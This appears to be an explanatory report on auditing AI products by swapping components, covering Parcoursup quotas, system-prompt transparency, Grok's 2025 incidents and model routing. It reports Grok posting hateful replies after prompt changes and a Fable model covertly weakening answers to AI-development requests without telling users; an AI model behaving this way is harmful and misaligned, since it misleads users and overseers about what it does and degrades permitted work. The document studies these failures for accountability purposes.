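Many AI products can give different answers to the same request because the model generates text partly at random. Suppose the hardship assistant recommends the student's grant in 80% of runs. Two runs of the unchanged product will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A tester who ran each case once before and once after a replacement could therefore report an R of 0.32 even if the replacement had no effect.

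The remedy is to run each case many times in both configurations and compare the shares. If pᵢ is the probability of a grant in case i with the old component and pᵢ′ the probability with the new one, the measure becomes the average gap:

D = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − pᵢ′|

When the outputs involve no randomness, every probability is 0 or 1, and D equals R. Suppose a new prompt lowers the student's chance from 80% to 60%. With ten runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 20 points, as large as the effect. With a hundred runs of each, it falls to about 6 points. The tester should also compare two sets of runs of the old configuration to see how large a gap appears by chance alone.

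If a student asked once and was refused, even a perfect measurement can't show whether she would also have been refused under the old prompt. It can show that the new prompt doubled her risk of refusal, from 20% to 40%.

### Dividing the credit between components

Suppose the programme adopts the new weights and the reserve together. The admitted group changes from C, B, A to E, A, D, so four applicants get a different result. It is not obvious how many of those four changes are due to the weights, because the effect of the weights depends on whether the reserve is already in place.

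The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a joint gain among players in a game, averages over the possible orders. Let v be the number of applicants whose result differs from the original. Replacing the weights alone gives v = 2, adding the reserve alone also gives 2, and doing both gives 4. The weights add 2 if they change first and 4 − 2 = 2 if they change second:

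Credit to the weights = ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (4 − 2) = 2

The reserve gets 2 by the same calculation. The shares always add up to the total, which is the method's main attraction.

The two changes do not act independently, although an even split makes it look as though they do. Once the reserve is in place, changing the weights alters four results. B, C and E are new changes, but A, which the reserve had pushed out, comes back in and cancels an earlier change, so the total rises by only two.

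The average also hides what happened to individuals. Applied to each applicant's own result, the method attributes C's loss entirely to the weights and D's gain entirely to the reserve. It splits B's loss equally between the two, although B would have kept a place if only one had changed. For A, who gets in both before and after, it attributes a gain of half a place to the weights and a loss of half a place to the reserve. With two components, a tester can easily publish all four results alongside the average. The eight components in the AI product would need 256 configurations even with only one alternative for each, so a tester would have to sample them, preferably starting with pairs that seem likely to interact.

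### Backup causes

Two components can each have an R of zero and still together be the whole reason for an outcome. Suppose the student mentions that she has stopped eating, and both the platform's filter and the model developer's filter would block that message. Replacing either filter with a more permissive one doesn't change the outcome, because the other still blocks the message, so each company could truthfully report that its filter made no difference.

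In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern handle such cases by giving each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on it. A component that is not a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each supporter could have reversed the result alone and has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter could reverse the result, so each has a degree of 1/6. When both filters block the student at the same moment, each has a degree of 1/2. A tester who finds that replacing either component alone does not change the outcome should therefore replace the components in pairs.

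Filters usually run in sequence, which makes the case closer to another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Chockler and Halpern treat only Suzy's throw as a cause, and give it a degree of responsibility of 1/2 because Billy's throw was a backup. (A more detailed model that records which rock hits can raise her degree to 1, unless one rules out the odd possibility that Billy's accurate throw misses.) Similarly, if the platform's filter stops the message, the developer's filter never receives it. A log can show which filter stopped the message, but replacing the filters one at a time cannot.

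Redundancy is often deliberate. Chockler and Halpern point out that a low degree of responsibility can indicate fault tolerance, since the system keeps working when a part fails. An engineer who removed both filters because each had scored zero would leave the student with no protection.

Chockler and Halpern also separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone could have expected beforehand. In a firing squad of ten where one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which, the person holding that rifle has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A replacement test only concerns responsibility in this causal sense. Their definition of blame adds knowledge but leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, which both seem necessary for a moral judgement.

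### Components that pass alone and fail together

B keeps the place under the new weights alone and under the reserve alone, so an auditor who checked each change separately would have reported no harm to B. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove a general result of this kind in *Fairness Under Composition*, where fairness requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar probabilities of each outcome.

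The main example is online advertising. Suppose two people are equally suited to a job, and an employer has a 60% probability of bidding to show each of them its advertisement. A grocery company competes for the same slot. It has a 50% probability of bidding for the person who buys more groceries and a 10% probability for the other, and it wins whenever it bids. Each advertiser is fair by its own measure, but the job advertisement reaches the person who buys more groceries only 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6) and the other person 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6).

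Dwork and Ilvento show that for any two tasks on which people differ, some fair components combine into an unfair system, whatever rule the system uses to break ties. Not all fair components do, but they expect the problem to be common in practice. They cite research by Lambrecht and Tucker in which advertising intended to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers competed for the same people's attention. Components that look unfair can also combine into a fair system, so neither a good nor a bad result for one component settles whether the whole system is fair.

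A system can sometimes be repaired without changing any of its components. If the system tosses a coin to choose an advertiser before either one looks at the person, the job advertisement reaches both people 30% of the time. The fault lay in the order of the steps, and testing the employer's and the grocer's rules separately would not have revealed it.

Dwork and Ilvento also stress the choice of outcome. A college place may be worthless to someone without enough financial aid, so a fairness audit might need to check whether an applicant received at least one offer with adequate aid. For the hardship assistant, the outcome to measure is whether the student got the 400 euros, because a test of the model's recommendation alone would miss cases where an officer rejected it.

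### What the national quotas decide in France

Evidence on the quotas suggests that the part of Parcoursup France published is important, although the six-applicant example could give the opposite impression. The Assemblée nationale says the platform alters programmes' lists only at the margin to satisfy the social and regional quotas. That may be right for most applicants, but the national component was decisive for the scholarship holders who owed their offers to the quotas. The ethics committee put their number at 17,000, an estimate that comes from a replacement test.

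Some programmes also fail to reach their scholarship quotas, and some candidates receive "excessive priority", according to a note by Julien Combe and Denis Sokolov reported in RTL's *Parcoursup* (2026). The Institut des politiques publiques, a research institute in Paris, published the note in October 2026. Combe and Sokolov propose applying the quotas throughout the admissions procedure and adjusting priorities as candidates reply to their offers. In their simulations on 2024 data, these changes raised the average rate at which programmes fulfilled their quotas from 68% to 88%, according to Le Café pédagogique's *Parcoursup* (2026).

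The six applicants show why replies matter. Suppose F holds a scholarship, as D does. With equal weights and one reserved place, the programme calls C, B and D, and D declines. If the rule still counts D's offer, the software calls A next and the programme ends up with no scholarship holders. Under a rule that took D's reply into account, the software would call F instead.

Changing a national rule produced a large improvement of 20 percentage points, but this was in a simulation on a single year's data, and a different quota rule might change who applies. The figure does not show whether the quotas or the local ranking rules matter more, because it measures how far programmes meet a target, not how many applicants' results change. Comparing the two would require running the same test on the local rules, most of which remain unpublished.

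Small details of an allocation rule can have large effects. *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority* (2026) examines school admissions in Chile, where some programmes have two overlapping kinds of reserved place and the software fills them in sequence. The study covers 127 cases, each a programme in one admissions cycle. With the order in use, 25 cases fell short of the study's standard for filling reserved places, by 285 places in total. Reversing the order raised these figures to 104 cases and 962 places, a change that a parent who knew only the size of each reserve could not have predicted.

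France's national rules also affect how long people wait. In *Parcoursup*, a statement for the Société informatique de France, the country's computing society, Alayrangues (2026) blames the platform's slowness on the ban on ranking choices at the start. If all applicants ranked all their choices, the computation for the main phase would take a few minutes. Alayrangues also objects to blaming software for a shortage of places. In the example, three of the six applicants get no place whatever the weights and reserve. With equal weights and no reserve, a fourth place would admit E without displacing anyone, so the number of places should be tested like any other component.

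### When outsiders cannot replace anything

A rejected applicant or the student can sometimes change the input, even though the applicant cannot rerun a university's ranking with different weights and the student cannot swap the assistant's model. Someone with access to the assistant could send pairs of requests that differ in one detail, such as whether they include a bank statement. Comparing the responses would show whether that detail affects the output of the whole system, but not which component is responsible.

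Occasionally the owner replaces a component, and outsiders can study the effect. In 2019 the French ministry imposed a common method for setting scholarship quotas on most public programmes. The quota became the percentage of scholarship holders among the applicants plus two points, with a floor of 5%. L'Étudiant's *Quotas de boursiers dans Parcoursup un changement discret* (2019) reported that the quota for law at Panthéon-Assas rose from 2% to 12%. Two-year technical courses and preparatory classes were outside the new method, so a researcher could use them as a rough comparison group. The comparison could mislead, because a committee might have changed its own weights in the same spring without outsiders knowing.

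Anyone who has both the marks and the final ranking can try to infer the maths weight. In the six-applicant example, the ranking C, B, A, E, D, F is consistent with any maths weight between about 45% and 57%, while E, A, B, D, C, F requires more than 75%. Six applicants are enough to tell the two policies apart, and thousands would narrow the range much further. The Court of Auditors reconstructed the local rules in a similar way, but it relied on data that students and journalists do not have. The method also assumes a simple weighted average, and a committee that raised a few marks by hand could distort the estimate.

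An outsider without such data can ask the owner to run the replacement test. The outsider supplies the cases and the alternative weights or prompt, and the owner returns the number of outcomes that changed. This lets the owner keep its weights secret, but the outsider has to trust that the owner tested the configuration it actually uses.

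## Check the system prompt

The system prompt is probably the easiest component to replace in a test, because it is ordinary text. A new prompt changes the model's input, and therefore its output, but not the numbers inside it. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that a new prompt can alter a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full update.

The system prompt can have a large effect. In July 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a study mode that guides students towards an answer instead of giving it to them. The company said the mode ran on system instructions it had written with teachers and other specialists. Willison, a programmer with a long-running blog, cites study mode in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* as an example of a developer creating an entire feature with a prompt.

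The model's developer may write some of these instructions, the business customer that builds a product adds more, and the user's message comes last. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, was published in May 2024 and ranked OpenAI's messages first, then the business customer's, then the user's. If the university's prompt requires a bank statement and the student asks the hardship assistant to do without one, the model should therefore follow the university's prompt. But if that prompt conflicts with OpenAI's, the model should follow OpenAI's.

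Developers train models to follow this order, but the training is imperfect. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models often failed to follow complex instructions, particularly in long conversations.

### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed instructions for failures of its chatbot Grok in 2025. Both failures involved the bot on the social network X, where users type "@grok" in a post to get a public reply.

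On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one that started with a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics. The South African government says there is no evidence of persecution, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025). xAI said that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, according to its statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

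xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and this change had bypassed it. The company promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock, IT-Online reported. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It did not name the employee or release the wording of the unauthorised instruction.

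Publishing the prompt had its first serious test on 8 July, when Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time people could consult the published prompt, and they found a likely cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had added an instruction over the 4 July weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Willison first guessed that this line and one next to it caused the problem.

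A few days later xAI gave a different explanation. At about 11 pm on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot had added old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. They stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three lines that xAI held responsible. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two were instructions to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI wrote that together these lines made the bot go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

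None of this was in the published prompts. Willison searched the prompts' history and did not find the line about offending people (*Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*). So if xAI's account is right, outsiders who used the published text to explain the incident blamed the wrong lines.

xAI found the three lines through what it called ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour stops. This is a replacement test, but xAI published no counts, so nobody outside can tell whether one line would have been enough. There is a second piece of evidence in the full statement, which a Dutch-language web page, *groks instructies*, reproduces. Other services that used Grok models were unaffected, xAI wrote, which is what one would expect if the fault lay in text that only the bot on X received.

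### What an audit of the model would have found

An auditor who examined the model perfectly on 13 May would have found nothing wrong, because only the model's instructions changed the next day. In July, xAI had already done more than audit the model, since its usual procedure was to test a new model alone and then again with the bot's prompt and tools attached. But even a flawless test of the whole configuration on 6 July could not have covered lines added on 7 July.

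A broader audit might have tested the model with bad prompts. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that the prompt was the whole explanation because he thought a small prompt change could not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Bicking believed that Grok's response to the change reflected a looser approach to model safety. This is a good objection to xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The model had not changed, but a different one might have ignored the same instructions. Testing this would require giving the July instructions and the same threads to several companies' models. If only Grok produced racist or Nazi replies, the prompt and the model were both decisive. xAI's statement includes no such comparison.

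Bicking's objection is weaker for the May incident. Business customers want a model that brings up a subject when they instruct it to, and a shop might use this ability to advertise a sale, so an auditor would probably have recorded Grok's behaviour as normal obedience. The failure was that one employee could change the bot's instructions without anyone else's approval, so the records to check were those showing who had edited the prompt and who had reviewed the edit.

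### The same fact in two places

Prompts can also distort results without anyone intending it. Suppose the university's software adds a line to the hardship assistant's prompt stating that the student comes from abroad. This could affect the result differently than if she had mentioned it herself.

Neumann and colleagues tested that assumption on six models from 2024, a larger and a smaller one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used 50 descriptions of people, such as "socialist", "Christian" or "unionized worker", based mainly on the categories that European data protection law treats as sensitive. In one condition the system prompt identified the user as a member of a group, and in another the user's message did. A control condition left this information out, and two further conditions gave only the user's tastes and habits as clues to the group.

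In the first experiment, each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 kinds of user, for a total of 2,500 texts per condition. A separate program scored how negative each text was, from 0 to 1. For each group described, the researchers subtracted the lowest score from the highest to see how much the description depended on who was asking, then averaged these ranges. The table gives the average range with the user's identity in the system prompt minus the average range with it in the user's message.

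| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller model | −0.003 (GPT-4o mini) | 0.227 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.062 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) |
| Larger model | 0.127 (GPT-4o) | 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.197 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

In five of the six models, descriptions varied more when information about the user was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The gap was wider in each company's larger model. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who claim to be moderate but keep an unequal economy in place. It gave a neutral description when the same fact was in the user's message, writing that centrists take ideas from left and right.

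The second experiment was closer to the hardship grant. The models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios from fields such as financial services, healthcare and disaster response. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of cases and −1 when they disagree on every pair. In an organ transplant scenario, the user's race had no bearing on which patient should come first. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

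When the identity was stated outright, placing it in the system prompt moved rankings further from the control than placing it in the user's message did, in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the identity was only hinted at, placing it in the user's message had the larger effect in the larger models. The evidence on rankings is therefore more mixed than the evidence on descriptions.

Another problem with the design is that the two conditions differ in content as well as position. The user's message contained only the statement of identity, such as "I am a Christian", while the system prompt contained the identity plus an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". The extra instruction might explain much of the gap, and it would certainly help explain why Claude wrote about centrists as a socialist might. A cleaner test would put identical sentences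 in both places. The study is good evidence that a short line in a system prompt can change how a model describes people and ranks cases, but weaker evidence that position alone has this effect.

This criticism doesn't undermine Neumann and colleagues' practical point that audits should cover system prompts along with training data and outputs. If they don't, a university that noticed its assistant ranking foreign students lower could not tell whether the cause was its own prompt, the platform's, or a combination of the two.

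### What three developers publish

Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in November 2025 that two of eight developers, Anthropic and xAI, published their chatbots' system prompts. OpenAI, Google, Meta and three Chinese companies did not. By April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major developer that published its prompts, possibly because xAI had stopped updating its collection. In about May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks open-source projects, listed the collection's last change as six months old.

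| Developer | Published | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | One version of the core chat prompt for each current model | Versions for chats with web search on, and the descriptions of tools |
| xAI | Prompts for the Grok chatbot and the bot on X, and text it adds to business customers' requests | The lines behind the July incident, and probably recent changes |
| OpenAI | Instructions for Codex, its coding agent | ChatGPT's prompt, and text it adds to business customers' requests |

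Anthropic is fairly open about the limits of what it publishes. Its *System prompts* explains that the published version applies to "some chats with web search turned off", and that other chats use unpublished versions. A reader who had search on would be studying the wrong text. The published version also leaves out tool descriptions, which matter because they can contain instructions about when to use a tool and what to do with the result.

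The second gap is that Anthropic's published updates do not apply to requests that business customers send directly to a model. In August 2025 Willison noticed that GPT-5 gave the correct date in answer to such requests although the requests did not include it, and concluded that OpenAI was adding its own prompt. Willison asked for official documentation, arguing that customers should know everything that goes into the model. The university would have the same interest.

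Products also insert text during a conversation. Codex has a feature that keeps the agent working until it meets a goal or uses up its budget, and this feature relies largely on prompts that the software adds at the end of each turn. Outsiders can read these prompts because OpenAI publishes the program's source code. Outsiders cannot read such prompts in most chatbots, and a page that shows only the opening prompt would omit them.

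Finally, no developer's page includes the prompts its customers write. The sentence that led to the student losing her grant would be in the university's prompt or the platform's, so Anthropic or OpenAI could publish all of their own prompts without revealing it.

When a system prompt is public, readers can see how it changes. Grok 4 gave some odd answers in July 2025, partly because it had searched the web for its own opinions. xAI then changed the prompts, and Willison (2025) quoted the new lines, including one that required answers to come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. In April 2026, Willison compared the prompts of two successive Claude models to see what Anthropic had changed.

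### Is the published text the one in use?

Readers of a published prompt have to trust the company's claim that the product uses it. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and after the July incident Willison urged the company to automate the updates. Automation would prevent forgotten updates, but it might not have helped in July, because the old instructions came in through other code.

The company can record the complete text that reaches the model, after every program has added its part. An auditor with access to these records could compare them with the published prompt. An outsider without access can give the published prompt to the same model directly, ask it and the chatbot the same questions many times, and compare the answers. A persistent difference would suggest that the chatbot receives something else, though hidden text in the direct route could also cause it. Similar answers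 would be only mildly reassuring, because an instruction about one politician, for example, would have no effect on a test that never mentioned that politician.

Asking the chatbot for its instructions is no substitute, because some companies instruct it to keep the prompt confidential, and a model can also invent an answer. When a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the chatbot, would not show its prompt, Willison first took this for a deliberate restriction and then thought it might be a display fault. The fragments it did show might also have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a search. Willison concluded that nobody outside the company could tell.

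### System prompts as evidence of neutrality

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, requires US agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the order's requirement to be open about such judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents.

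The Office of Management and Budget issued the detailed rules on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets a minimum that agencies must request from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. System prompts belong to a second, "enhanced" level, which an agency may request if it thinks the planned use calls for it. That level also covers prompts and filters added by a reseller or other company that did not develop the model. An agency that requested only the minimum could therefore buy an assistant with full documentation of the model but no information about the instructions it runs on.

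Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) sent its buyers a letter on applying the memo. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable.

Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts "a free pass". The second charge is a little too strong, because under the memo agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them. But a long contract could run for years before then.

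More basically, the wording of a prompt is poor evidence of how a model will behave. The instructions that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts also described Grok as holding to "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality". Those are almost exactly the government's two principles, and a vendor could have submitted that text as proof of compliance. An agency would learn more by testing the model with the prompt on politically sensitive questions. The memo lets it ask for the results of such tests, but these are also in the optional part. The agency would need to repeat the tests whenever the vendor changed the prompt.

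### Trade secrets and manipulation

Companies sometimes object that competitors would copy a published prompt or that users would exploit it, but secrecy was not protecting prompts very well. When Anthropic first published its own in August 2024, uncovering other companies' prompts had already become a hobby, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic has kept publishing its prompts for more than two years. The French developer Mistral released its coding agent's prompts with the source code, and xAI's licence lets other people reuse Grok's prompts.

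These companies evidently found the drawbacks acceptable for the prompts they chose to publish. They may have chosen the ones that mattered least, and Anthropic's decision to withhold some versions suggests it still sees a reason for secrecy. Nobody seems to have measured whether publication makes manipulation more common. In July 2025, though, users got hateful replies from Grok while no outsider could read its instructions, so secrecy did little to protect xAI on that occasion.

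The trade secret argument is strongest for a small company whose product is mostly a prompt for someone else's model. It is much weaker for the university, which has no competitors for its hardship grants and whose prompt should contain little beyond the rules students are already entitled to know.

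## Check which model and which tools handled the request

The same prompt can produce different results in different models, and a product's router may pick a different model for each message. That model may then call a search engine or a database and take most of its answer from the results. To find out why the hardship assistant turned the student down, an investigator needs to know which model received her request and what its tools returned, even if the university has already handed over the prompt.

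### How a router chooses

Routers exist largely to save money, since many requests are easy enough for a small model that costs less and answers sooner. A simple router predicts how well each model would handle a request, subtracts a penalty for cost, and picks the model with the highest score:

score = q − λc

Here q is the predicted chance of a good answer in percentage points, c is the cost in cents, and λ is the number of points the company will give up to save one cent. Suppose a small model has an 80% chance of answering the student's request correctly and costs 0.1 cents, while a large one has a 90% chance and costs 2 cents. If λ is 4, the small model scores 79.6 and the large one 82, so the large model gets the request. If λ is 6, the scores are 79.4 and 78, so the small model gets it. Changing λ doubles the student's risk of a wrong answer from 10% to 20%, even though both models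 and the prompt stay the same.

A company could raise λ when its servers are busy, so the same request might go to one model at noon and another at midnight. It can also use a separate check to send topics it considers risky to a more cautious or less capable model.

### GPT-5's router

OpenAI put a router at the centre of ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-5 was a group of models. VentureBeat listed four variants (regular, mini, nano and pro) and an optional "thinking" mode for harder tasks, in which a model reasons at length before it answers.

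Part of GPT-5's router failed on the first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). People disappointed by GPT-5 that Thursday could have judged the product accurately but underestimated its best models.

Willison (2025) quotes a longer list of Altman's promises. OpenAI would adjust the router's "decision boundary", roughly the point at which it treats a request as hard enough for more thinking, and would be more open about which model was answering. Paying subscribers could also keep using GPT-4o, an older model. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, suggested that routing might still be the future of AI.

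The next month OpenAI began to route by risk as well. It announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would soon go to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". In its own tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently. By 28 September it was testing the system on the broader category of "sensitive and emotional topics", according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). The switch applied to single messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder reported that the switch was obvious only to users who asked.

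A person in distress may well get a better answer this way. But someone who had chosen GPT-4o and didn't think to ask which model had answered would attribute the reply to GPT-4o. The problem is worse for a researcher using ChatGPT to compare how two models respond to distress, because both sets of messages might go to the same third model.

### What users learn about switching in late 2026

OpenAI has since withdrawn much of the automatic selection based on a request's difficulty. Plus and Pro subscribers set the amount of thinking themselves. After an update to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI said the same model now gave them both instant replies and deeper reasoning. Business workspaces still have a setting that adds thinking automatically.

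A product name can cover several models. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a user who picks GPT-6 gets GPT-6 Sol at every thinking level except Pro, which uses GPT-6 Astra. A user who leaves the menu on "Latest" moves to a newer model when OpenAI updates that setting, while one who picked GPT-5.6 Sol keeps it. An organisation that tested "Latest" in the summer may therefore be using a different model by December.

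| Product | What leads to a change of model | What the user sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, paid plans | The user reaches a limit on thinking or on the Pro model | When the allowance resets, if that information is available |
| ChatGPT Voice | A search or a harder question | The user chooses the second model in advance |
| Claude apps with Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 | A safety check flags the request or other text the model reads | A notice, and a label naming the model that answered |
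| Claude through the API, the direct connection for software | The same checks | Nothing unless the customer's software passes it on |

The voice product can use more than one model in a conversation. GPT-Live-1 handles the speech, and since September 2026 the product has been able to call GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and hard questions, according to an OpenAI release note (2026).

An earlier version of OpenAI's help page disclosed safety routing in the sentence "ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety". The newer version omits that sentence, and readers of the current page can't tell whether OpenAI ended the practice or only shortened the text.

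Anthropic gives more notice. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that when a check flags certain requests, a less capable Claude model answers instead, and that users can turn this switching off. The checks also cover memory, search results and attached files, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. If a toxicology student attaches her research proposal to show why she needs money, the proposal might switch her conversation to the weaker model, and the model menu then stays on that model until she changes it back. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes much the same arrangement for the more capable Fable models.

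The notice may not reach people who use Claude inside another company's product. Through the API, Anthropic switches models only if the customer has set up a fallback. Without one, the customer's software receives a reason for stopping and the HTTP status code 200, which normally means success. A badly written platform could therefore record a blocked request as completed. Even a well-written platform might fall back to a cheaper model without telling the university or the student.

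Anthropic's openness is partly the result of complaints. The system card for Fable 5, released in June 2026, described a limit on requests to help develop leading AI models. Fable would still respond to these requests, but with measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness" that were "not visible to the user" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions entirely. Under the original policy, users could not have told from an accurate "Fable 5" label that an answer had been weakened.

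### Wrongly configured servers at Anthropic

Requests can also go to the wrong servers by accident. On 5 August 2025, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version with a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) puts the initial share at about 0.8%. The share rose after Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers on 29 August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it peaked at 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

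About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server. This is much higher than the share of requests affected because each person sends many. Even if only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a user who sent 45 independent requests would have a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. The requests were not independent, though, because the routing was "sticky". After one message went to a wrong server, the next ones in the conversation probably did too, so some people would have had repeated problems while their colleagues noticed nothing.

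The share also varied by cloud provider. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

Two more faults appeared in late August. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other fault affected the code that picks each next token (a word or word fragment). A bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes caused that code to exclude the most probable token.

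The compiler bug had existed for some time, but a workaround that Anthropic's engineers added in December 2024 for a related problem happened to hide it. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. A replacement test would have correctly shown that the new code was decisive, since the old code gave good answers, but an engineer who stopped there would have missed the compiler bug.

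The routing fault lasted 30 days, from 5 August to 4 September, according to the dates in Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025). Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a seemingly routine change to its traffic that day.

### Why the evaluations missed the faults

A fault that affects few requests barely changes an average score. Suppose Anthropic had put 1,000 test questions through the live service while 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers. About eight questions would have been affected, lowering the score by at most 0.8 points. If the model normally gets 80% right, the standard error of the score is about 1.3 points, so the drop would have been too small to distinguish from chance. According to Anthropic, Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake, and a test that marks only the final answer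 would then record a success.

A test might have caught the fault at 16%, if it had gone through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic did not run its quality evaluations continuously on the live systems then, but has since promised to. The compiler bug was even harder to reproduce, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on.

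Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not reported, so the engineers often could not see the bad answers. Most users would probably want to keep that restriction, but it means a company may depend on complaints to find a fault in its own routing.

Mike Hearn complained on the technology forum Hacker News that Anthropic's main response was to rely more on evaluations. InfoQ quotes him as saying that the test for the compiler bug only printed outputs and didn't seem to be a proper unit test (an automatic check of one piece of code). His criticism is fair, particularly for the routing fault. Anthropic knew which kind of server each request was supposed to reach, so software could have checked whether it got there, without any statistics.

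Anthropic also stated that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Nothing in its account contradicts this, but users could not have checked it themselves, because answers that get worse at busy times look much the same whether the cause is a bug or a cost-saving rule.

### Searches that settle the answer

The model usually chooses which tool to call from a list of descriptions in its input. If the student asks about the income ceiling for a grant, the assistant might search the university's documents, search the web, or answer from its training. A web search could return another university's ceiling, and the model could then apply the wrong rule without a reasoning error.

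In July 2025, users discovered that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for his posts on the subject. It received 10 web pages and 19 posts, and answered "Israel". *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (MacRumors, 2025) reported that when Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked Grok about the conflict, 54 of the 64 citations in the response concerned Musk's views. *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (The Star, 2025) reported that the behaviour surprised some experts.

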